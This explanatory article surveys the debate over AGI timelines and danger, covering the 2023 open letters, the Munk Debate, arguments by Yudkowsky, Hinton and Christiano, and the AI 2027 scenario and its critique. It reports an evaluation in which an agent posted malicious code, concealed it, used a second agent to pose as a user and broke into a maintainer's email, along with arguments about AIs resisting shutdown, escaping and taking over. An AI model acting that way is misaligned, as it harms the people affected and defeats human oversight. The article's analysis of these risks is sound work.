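# The public debate over when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it would be

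## What is in dispute, and how it became public in 2023

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work as well as people can. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive and how dangerous it would be. They had long argued about both questions mainly among themselves, but the general public joined the debate in the spring of 2023, a few months after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Within three months, some of the world's best-known computer scientists had publicly taken opposing sides, through two open letters, a resignation from Google and a debate in Toronto.

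### The terms of the argument

AGI has no agreed definition, and forecasters often mean different things by it. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, used the term in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) for systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". That is a much stricter standard than matching an ordinary office worker. Someone who expects AGI by the weaker standard in 2030 and someone who expects it by the stricter one in 2040 may not disagree, so a predicted date means little unless the forecaster defines AGI.

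A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Forecasters usually summarize theirs with a median, the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster whose median for AGI is 2040 therefore sees an even chance that it comes later or never, and may still think 2030 quite possible.

Most of the technical argument is about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors. Engineers first train an LLM to predict text, typically the next word in a passage, and then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions. They have improved these models largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and training. Many forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on whether scaling LLMs is enough to reach it or something else is needed.

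An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. People in the field sometimes give their personal probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe, which they half-jokingly call their p(doom). Skeptics are people who doubt that AGI is near, whatever they think of its dangers. Risk researchers may expect AGI soon or much later, but they argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

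### Two questions that come apart

When AGI might come and how dangerous it would be are separate questions, and a simple product shows how they fit together. Over any given period, say the next twenty years:

P(catastrophe from AGI) = P(AGI arrives) × P(catastrophe, if AGI arrives)

Suppose one person gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in that time and thinks that catastrophe would follow in one case out of ten. Another gives AGI only a 10% chance but thinks catastrophe would follow in half the cases. Both end up with a p(doom) of 5%, though they agree about almost nothing. The product also sets a ceiling, because the chance of a catastrophe from AGI can never be higher than the chance that AGI arrives. (Weaker AI could do terrible harm too, for instance by helping somebody to make a weapon, and a full p(doom) would have to add that in.)

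People in the debate hold all or nearly all of the possible combinations of views on timing and danger. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute, thinks superhuman AI may be close and could wipe out humanity. In an interview with the Canadian outlet The Hub in June 2023, he called it "very imminent stuff". Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, told the same interviewer that she did not see human-level machines or an existential threat in the near future. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, doubts that LLMs will lead to AGI but signed the 2023 call for a pause in AI development.

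The remaining position is that AI will come fairly soon and be safe. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, came closest to holding it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, counted him among the experts who thought AI smarter than people could arrive in a few years. LeCun's own remarks were more guarded. He believed that LLMs lacked essential components and that nothing would take over the world "anytime soon". But he was unworried mainly because he expected engineers to make such machines safe whenever they learned to build them.

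The two answers can still influence each other. Bengio said he would be worried even if superhuman AI were twenty years off, because societies act slowly, and he cited the decades governments had spent doing little about climate change. On that view, a shorter timeline would make AGI more dangerous because it would leave less time to prepare. LeCun expected gradual progress, with engineers testing each machine on a computer they could switch off, so he thought they would have time to make AI safe as they developed it.

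### March to May 2023: two letters and a resignation

The spring's first event was an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety rules and submit to independent audits. In the longer term, the signatories asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, legal liability for harm done by AI, and public money for safety research, among other measures.

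The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the heads of several nonprofit groups. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. The letter is dated 22 March. By 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported on it, it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Someone had posted the text on social media before the embargo ended, and people had added false names. The institute then tightened its checks. The count reached 27,565 by 5 May and later passed 31,000. Bengio, Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the physicist John Hopfield appear near the top of the list.

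People with very different worries could sign this letter because it raised several at once. Its questions began with propaganda and job losses, then went on to "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber and replace people, and finally to the loss of control over civilization. It gave no date for AGI. In answers to critics published two days later, the Future of Life Institute told readers who still thought AGI was hype, "That's OK". It argued that malicious people could use even present systems to do harm, and that nobody knew how powerful the systems would become. That argument fits Marcus's views, so his signature shows that he was worried enough about powerful AI to want a halt, but not that he predicted human extinction.

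The institute acknowledged that six months would not be enough for the whole program. It hoped that a pause would let companies that were racing one another coordinate, and would build political will for measures that would take longer. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them, but the AI laboratories did not pause.

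Geoffrey Hinton had not signed. He was 75, had done much of the early work on neural networks, the kind of program that underlies every LLM, and had joined Google in 2013 when it bought his firm for $44 million. On 1 May *The New York Times* published an interview in which he said he had left the company. Fortune (2023) reported the same day that he regretted his life's work because of the ways people could misuse it, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it otherwise. Hinton at once corrected some readers who took his resignation as a protest against Google. In a Twitter message reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), he said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly". Sara Brown, writing for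 MIT's business school, noted that he also gave his age as a reason.

Hinton's opinion on timing had changed. He said in an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, which Fortune (2023) quoted on 4 May, that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He added, "I think they're very close to it now". He was a little more cautious with the BBC. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* reported him as saying that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, as far as he could tell, but that he thought they soon might be.

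LeCun, who had worked with Hinton in Toronto in the 1980s, told The Hub that Hinton used to think human-level intelligence was 50 or 100 years away. Hinton now thought it was perhaps 20 years away, LeCun said, and so had begun to think about consequences that had not troubled him before. These figures are the recollection of a friend who disagreed with Hinton, so they deserve some caution. Hinton and Bengio later gave forecasts of their own. But LeCun's account helps explain the disagreement. Hinton had changed his mind about when AGI would arrive, and this led him to worry about its dangers. LeCun said that he and others had been thinking about those dangers for years, and that he did not believe an intelligent system must want to dominate.

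Hinton was listed first among the signatories of the next document, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which came out on 30 May. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed the one-sentence form because he hoped more people would agree to a short text than to a long letter. The center, an American nonprofit, explained in a preamble that experts found it hard to speak up about the most severe risks, and that it wanted them to see how many others shared the concern.

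The tactic succeeded in attracting signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three is among the prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute listed for its pause letter. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement. Three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, did sign it: Hinton, Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman. Russell and Peter Norvig, who together wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed.

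A chief executive could sign the sentence without promising to change anything, because it contained no rule, no deadline and no request that any laboratory stop. It also gave no date for AGI, so someone who expected AGI in 2100 could have signed sincerely if they thought extinction was a real possibility. The pause letter, by contrast, made a precise demand but described the danger loosely. The number of signatures on either document therefore shows how many people were worried about AI in some way, but not how many expected AGI soon.

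### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Toronto series, held a debate at Roy Thomson Hall on the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat", with Bengio and Tegmark in favor and LeCun and Mitchell against (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Bengio and LeCun, now on opposite sides, had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, who had just changed his mind. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, followed by about forty minutes of discussion and closing statements. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had interviewed all four shortly beforehand, and The Hub published those conversations, which give the arguments at more length than the debate did.

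Bengio mainly argued that once AI smarter than people is easy to obtain, somebody will almost certainly instruct it in a way that leads to disaster, out of malice or from a misunderstanding of what it will do. He did not think GPT-4 was dangerous in itself. It lacked what he called System 2, the slow, deliberate thinking in which a person checks an idea before acting on it. Many laboratories were trying to add this ability, and he could not say whether they would need a few years or a few decades. He had changed his mind because the recent advances had come from more computing and data, without any new scientific idea.

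He also explained how a machine with no ill will might come to work against people, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. For a system with almost any goal, staying in operation is a useful step, because it cannot reach the goal if someone switches it off first. Controlling its surroundings helps it stay in operation, and those surroundings include people, whom it may need to please or fool. Nobody knows how to write down exactly what they want from a machine, so there is always some mismatch between the instruction and the intention, and Bengio feared that a very capable system would amplify it.

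Tegmark described three routes to human extinction. In the first, an AI relentlessly pursues a goal that conflicts with human goals, much as people have driven species extinct by clearing forests for money, without wanting to kill the animals. In the second, an AI perfectly obeys an owner who wants to kill as many people as possible. In the third, competition removes people from power, even if no AI goes rogue and no one wants to kill. Companies with human managers and armies with human generals lose to those without them, and the same happens to governments, until people have no control over events and no economic use. Tegmark thought the third route was the most obvious and the least discussed.

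LeCun considered safety an ordinary engineering problem. He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe in 2023 to asking how to make turbojets safe in 1930, before anyone had built one. He argued that AGI would not emerge by surprise from an existing system. People would have to design it step by step, and if they found they could not make it safe, they would not build it, just as governments had given up on nuclear-powered cars and rockets. He expected future machines to have no wish to dominate, because that wish comes from the evolution of social animals with hierarchies. He said baboons and chimpanzees have it but orangutans do not. He also argued that the people opposing criminals and terrorists are more numerous and better funded, and would have better AI.

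LeCun called present LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that within five years they would be replaced by systems that people could steer more easily. His confidence rested on his own design for such a system. He told Griffiths that nobody had built it and that "we don't know if it works", and a moment later said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." The argument about criminals depends on the same design, because defenders can have better AI than attackers only if somebody knows how to make a very powerful AI that does what the defenders want.

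Mitchell did not think there was such a danger to engineer away. She argued that present systems are tools without desires or agency, and that people see minds in them because the systems use human language. These systems learn only from text, she said, whereas people learn from infancy by acting on the world, and much of what people learn that way is not in Wikipedia. Misuse was the only threat she found plausible, and she doubted that AI added anything new enough to end humanity, because many layers of institutions and technology protect a modern society from sudden shocks. She also thought that talk of extinction was itself harmful.

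To show how such talk spreads, Mitchell cited a story from *The New York Times* in which GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker about why. She had looked into it and found that a person had guided the model throughout, suggested the hiring service and typed everything in, because GPT-4 could not access the web. The Future of Life Institute had cited the same episode in March as evidence of danger, though it said more carefully that users could prompt the model into doing this. Neither side disputed that the model had produced a deceptive message. They disagreed about how much of the act to attribute to the person guiding it, and this disagreement recurred throughout the evening.

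### Where the debaters missed each other

Much of the disagreement was about whether the work of making AI safe could be assumed. LeCun denied that AI posed a threat because he expected engineers to remove it. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the threat so that engineers would start working to remove it. Both sides could accept that AI would be dangerous without a great deal of safety work and safe with it, and still vote differently on the resolution, depending on whether they assumed the work would be done.

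LeCun's reply about drives also failed to answer Bengio's argument. LeCun used orangutans to counter the fear that intelligence brings a desire for power, but Bengio's argument requires only a system that pursues some goal competently enough to notice that being switched off would prevent it from succeeding. To answer that, LeCun would have had to show that engineers can reliably build a machine that lets people stop it, which again depends on the design he had not tested.

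The resolution did not specify a date or a kind of AI, so it would be true even if the threat were sixty years away and came from a method nobody has invented. Yet all four speakers, and Griffiths in his questions, kept returning to how soon superhuman AI might come and whether LLMs would achieve it. Mitchell said that she could not possibly know what AI would be like in 500 years and then argued from what systems can do "right now", which answers the first question but leaves most of the second unanswered. Tegmark cited people who expected superhuman intelligence in two years or even one. His case did not need their forecasts, and citing them gave the audience a reason to think that the danger would vanish if the forecasts were wrong.

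The debate also took in questions of policy and priorities. Tegmark moved from the risk to the need for something like the agency that approves new medicines in the United States, and Bengio called regulation a huge part of the answer. A listener who disliked regulation might easily have voted against the resolution for that reason, even though whether a danger exists is a separate question from what governments should do about it. Mitchell argued on stage that the subject distracted people from misinformation and bias. That argument about priorities works only if the extinction risk is already known to be tiny, which the debate was supposed to settle. The tone did not help either. Tegmark spoke of "denialism", and Mitchell remarked that a product powerful enough to destroy humanity makes "great marketing".

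In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, Karl von Wendt (2023) summarized the four positions as he had heard them. He openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, so he may have summarized the other two less generously than they would have liked, but the table shows how far apart the numbers were.

| Debater | Is superhuman AI possible in the foreseeable future? | Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI |
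|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Yes | Above 10% |
| Bengio | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | No figure of his own |
| LeCun | Yes, though important elements are missing | About that of an asteroid wiping people out |
| Mitchell | No | Negligible |

According to von Wendt, Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million. If LeCun would have accepted that figure, his and Tegmark's estimates of the danger differed by a factor of at least ten million, though both answered yes on the timing. LeCun and Mitchell, who were on the same team, disagreed about the timing.

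Von Wendt's table at first gave Bengio, in the right-hand column, a 10 to 50% probability of existential catastrophe. Bengio wrote in to say that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and that it was not really his estimate either. It came from a show of hands he had asked for at a workshop on reinforcement learning (a method of training by reward), where most of the researchers knew little or nothing about AI safety. Von Wendt amended the table. By the product given earlier, the chance that superhuman AI destroys humanity can be no higher than the chance that it arrives. If one superhuman AI in ten led to disaster, the 10 to 50% range would fall to between 1 and 5%. Von Wendt was a careful and sympathetic listener who had just written a long analysis of the debate, so less attentive audiences have probably made the same mistake often.

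### The vote

Before the speeches, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it. About 92% said they were prepared to change their minds, which Griffiths thought might be a record for the series. The voting system broke down at the end, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands. Von Wendt counted the people visible behind the stage in the video and found almost a tie. The recording also briefly showed figures of 61% to 39% without explanation. The organizers then asked people to vote by email.

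Accounts of the result differ. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, gave the skeptics a gain of 4 points. A reader commenting under von Wendt's article quoted the organizers' tally of 64% to 36% alongside a 4-point gain, and guessed that rounding explained the mismatch. That is possible, since a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is 3.8 points, which rounds to 4, while the rounded percentages, 67% and 64%, differ by only 3. The organizers' own page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), now gives the outcome as "Swing: -3% (Con team win)", so 3 points is the better figure to use.

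The result is weak evidence whichever number one uses. Nobody has said how many people answered the email, and those who did may have differed from those who did not. According to one viewer, the speakers explained what "existential" meant only partway through, so some of the opening 67% may have been voting on a general unease about AI. In a notice of 28 June, Munk Debates (2023) wrote that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. That does not follow from the vote, because people who moved in opposite directions cancel each other out in a net swing of 3 points, and far more than 3 percent may have moved. LeCun and Mitchell won because the series rewards the side that gains ground, but the audience still backed Bengio and Tegmark by nearly two to one.

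## The case that AGI is near and could be catastrophic

People who expect AGI soon and fear what it will do usually rely on four premises, whether or not they set them out separately:

1. AI systems will keep getting more capable as companies scale them up and find new ways to train them.
2. AI will soon do much of the research that produces better AI, and progress will speed up as a result.
3. Training rewards a system for scoring well, which does not guarantee that it ends up with the goals its developers intended.
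4. People could not correct a system that had the wrong goals and was much more capable than they were.

Premises 1 and 2 are about when AGI will arrive, while 3 and 4 are about how dangerous it would be. The argument for danger depends on AI eventually overtaking people, but not on whether that happens in 2030 or 2090. Premise 2 is also relevant to danger, because developers who make ten years' progress in one year have less time to notice that something has gone wrong.

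### What supports each premise

After training a model to predict text, engineers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and a grader rewards the successful attempts. Risk researchers see no reason why progress should stop at the human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) cites the board game Go, where programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one in about a year. Go is a favorable case for such rapid progress because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of practice games against itself and learn from every result. Programming and mathematics offer fairly similar conditions, but running a hospital does not.

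Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who doubts that the second premise will come true soon, describes it fairly in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. In his account, a company has a fixed stock of computing power and data. Better AI uses that stock more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AI, and this loop repeats many times before it stops. In the extreme version, ten years of progress happen in about six months. Researchers call this a software-only singularity because it needs no new chips.

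The third premise starts from how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters can reward only what they see, so a model that does a job properly and one that only appears to have done it can get the same score. Geoffrey Hinton told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that a system producing answers people like may not be pursuing the goals they intended (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

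Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method, gave the same audience an example from a UK AI Security Institute test of Anthropic's Claude. To complete a challenge the evaluators had set, an agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. When human maintainers got in the way, it hid what it had done and used a second agent, posing as an ordinary user, to argue that the request was reasonable. It also broke into a maintainer's email. This is good evidence that a model can deceive people when deception helps it finish a task, but weaker evidence for the full third premise, because the agent was still working on the evaluators' task and had not formed a lasting aim of its own.

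The fourth premise is that a sufficiently capable system would succeed in stopping people from correcting it. To correct a system, people have to notice that its goals are wrong and then change them. Bengio's 2023 argument implies that a system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent both. Nobody can test the premise safely, so people argue about it mostly by analogy. Field, for example, quotes Hinton's comparison with asking a five-year-old to supervise an extremely tough adult.

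### Why the danger argument needs no date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, made the best-known argument that AGI would be dangerous in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, but they do not claim to know when somebody will build one.

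They argue that engineers build an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behavior scores well, without writing in its goals or knowing what drives its behavior. They cite evolution to show how far the result can drift from the target. It gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, and people later invented sweeteners that have the taste and almost no energy. On this argument, an AI would likewise come to want things that went along with high scores in training, and once it had more options, the best way to get them would have little to do with human welfare. A superintelligence would then use the world's resources for its own ends, and people would die as a side effect or because they were in the way. Developers could practice on weaker systems, but they would get only one attempt at the first system strong enough to defeat humanity, because if that attempt failed,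 nobody would survive to learn from it.

None of these steps includes a date. Both men also co-wrote *The Problem*, a separate introduction to the subject that is similarly imprecise about timing. In it, Bensinger and colleagues say they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Showing that LLMs had reached a dead end would change the date but not the rest of the argument. On this view, extra years help only if people use them to solve the alignment problem or to stop the technology.

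The argument is easiest to challenge on how much certainty it draws from the third premise. If training does not guarantee the intended goals, it follows only that things might go wrong. The conclusion that everyone dies also requires that nearly all the goals training might produce would be fatal to people, and that no later repair would work. Evolution is an imperfect guide because it could not inspect its results or start again, whereas engineers can test a model and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that testing works only until the system is clever enough to pass tests it ought to fail. Most other risk researchers accept some of this answer but put the probability well short of certainty.

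### Hinton, Bengio and Christiano on timing and risk

In May 2023, soon after leaving Google, Hinton wrote on Twitter that he expected, without much confidence, that AI would overtake human intelligence in 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043). Bengio gave the same range that summer, according to von Wendt's account after the Munk Debate. At the Toronto lectures in November 2026, Hinton said superintelligence was nearer than he had ever believed, Field reported. Bengio recommended the AI 2027 scenario, described below, as a way to notice important questions, but added that nobody can know the future.

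Hinton's estimates of the danger are more consistent than they look. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. They also quote him from April 2024 saying, "I actually think the risk is more than 50%", but that was a private judgment about an "existential threat" with no end date. In September 2026, he told the BBC that 10% was "a not unreasonable estimate" of the chance of extinction, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

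Christiano's recent statements are the most alarming from anyone in his position. He led alignment work at OpenAI, later headed safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in the autumn of 2026. Semafor says he had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. His change of mind is therefore more informative than another warning from a lifelong pessimist.

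Christiano gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures, a public series that Hinton hosts in Toronto, on the evenings of 9 to 11 November (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures 2026*). He began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By his definition, quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth as humans do now, and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, and he considered it terrible even if nobody did, because people would no longer govern themselves. He put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can, and he hoped governments would lower it by slowing development.

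In a podcast a week later, Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of a takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them much. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, these figures imply that he thinks people would lose control in roughly a third or more of the cases where it arrives. These are one expert's judgments, and he gave no formal model for them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano spoke as a private citizen and not for the board. His reasons for changing his mind included hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and an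 estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI research at Anthropic had sped up.

Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which he thinks would take between several months and a year. He argues that if a laboratory slowed down to make a dangerous system safe, a rival state that had stolen the system could carry on regardless, so slowing down later would do little good unless companies secure their work first. He admitted to Patel that few people share this view.

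### Laboratory leaders with similar dates

Some of the people building these systems expect AGI about as soon as Christiano does. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026) that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected it within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and one test he has proposed is whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower standard, "Minimal AGI", which is an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. In November 2026 Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

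Hassabis and Legg both signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023 and have continued to develop the technology. Those actions are consistent if they think the danger is real but that careful developers can manage it, perhaps better than whoever would replace them. They accept the first two of the four premises and give the last two less weight than Yudkowsky does. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who also signed the statement, takes the risks seriously but objects to people treating them in what he calls a quasi-religious way. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he complains that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

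All three run or help run companies that benefit from the belief that AGI is close, which is a reason to discount their dates somewhat. This reason applies less to Hinton, who left his position at Google so he could speak freely.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed account of how the four premises might play out, is a story that covers 2025 to 2027 almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. They wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from over 100 people, and published the story in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain represents whichever American laboratory is ahead.

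In mid-2025, AI agents that can use a computer go on sale and are impressive but unreliable. Late that year, OpenBrain builds enormous data centers and trains Agent-1 with about 200 times the computing power used to train GPT-4. The company focuses on making its models good at AI research, because faster research would keep it ahead of its competitors and of China.

By early 2026 in the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI. AI 2027 calls this a progress multiplier of 1.5, meaning that a week of research with AI achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates account for about half of AI progress, with more computing power supplying the rest. It also measures how fast algorithms improve, not how much they can improve in total. If researchers normally halved the cost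 of training a given model every year, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the easy gains ran out.

In mid-2026 the Chinese government brings its AI companies into one national effort and plans to steal OpenBrain's model. Late in the year AI begins to take jobs, junior programmers have trouble finding work, and 10,000 people protest in Washington.

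*AI 2027* has the loop in the second premise take over in 2027. In January, Agent-2, which never stops training, triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. The company's safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably escape, copy itself to other servers and survive there, though the team cannot tell whether it would. China steals Agent-2 in February, and OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder in March. By the middle of the year, agents are doing most of OpenBrain's research, and algorithmic progress is ten times as fast as it would be without AI. The agents then create Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher.

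In line with the third premise, training has given Agent-4 goals that differ from those in OpenBrain's written rules. Researchers find signs of this but can't prove it. The news leaks, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide what to do. In one ending, the committee fears losing the race with China and keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself, and within a few years the AIs kill nearly everyone. In the other, the committee locks Agent-4 down, goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and keeps control, although a very small group ends up with most of the power.

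*AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends up to the end of 2026, and its authors regarded that part as much better grounded than the rest. They thought the events of 2027 might plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI but did not predict that it would arrive then, since a forecaster may think 2027 likelier than any other year and still put most of the probability on later years. Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, had already moved to 2028 before publication. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* admits that they left the story in 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four out of five futures they considered possible.

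### The criticism of the timeline model

AI 2027 was published with a mathematical model to support its dates. The most thorough attack on the model came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. After going through the code as well as the text, titotal (2025) concluded in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the model's basic structure was unsound.

The model forecast a superhuman coder, which titotal describes as an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One version of it extended METR's measurements of time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a stated reliability. The authors started from 15 minutes at 80% reliability, with a first doubling that took 4.5 months. They then gave about 40% of the probability to a curve on which each doubling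 takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for every future doubling is therefore

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years, so it reaches an infinite time horizon before 2030 whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

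As titotal acknowledged, a curve that eventually breaks down can be a good approximation for a while, but he found little reason to choose this one. He fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and both matched well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. This seems the most damaging of his points, because it means the authors had to rely on their intuitions, rather than the data, to decide between AGI in a few years and something much slower.

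He found that the authors gave another 40% of the probability to a curve they called exponential, which grew faster than an exponential because they added the effect of AI speeding up research. When run backwards, the model implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had put the speedup from AI tools at 3 to 30%. The second version of the model, which the authors preferred, was supposed to start from a curve fitted to scores on a test of research engineering, but the code instead used a date that each forecaster had entered by hand. He also found that a graph Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared as the scenario's prediction had not come from the model.

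Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo in the comments. He agreed that the graph did not represent the model, dropped one of the arguments for the accelerating curve, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He defended the use of judgment. He argued that nobody has data on most of the things that matter, and he considered the model the least bad one available. Without the accelerating curve, he said, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, but the chance would still be above 10%. An updated version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030. Lifland at first wrote that the critique would not move his overall median significantly, then edited the comment to say it plausibly might.

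He was right that a model can rest on judgment and still be useful. But many readers had taken the graphs and code as evidence independent of the authors' opinions, and titotal showed that they mostly were not. Titotal's critique addressed only the dates, not the third and fourth premises, and he did not offer a forecast of his own.

### How the authors' forecasts moved

The authors have revised their dates several times and changed the milestones they were forecasting, so dates from different forecasts may not be comparable. The revisions began long before the scenario. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and had fallen to 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

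When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had median forecasts for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November 2025 these had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk essay the three wrote with two prominent skeptics. The essay defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people can do faster and more cheaply. The three changed their forecasts because of events since April and improvements to their forecasting model. Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland moved to 2033 in July after correcting the model and seeing evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down, then to 2035 when a new model gave later dates. Some newspapers exaggerated the delay by comparing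 the old modal year (the single most likely one) with the new medians.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), the next revision, went the other way and moved the dates earlier. Published in April 2026, it forecast when an automated coder would arrive, defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had released a better version of its time horizon measurements, and newly tested models had continued the fast trend, so both men shortened their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from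 three years to one.

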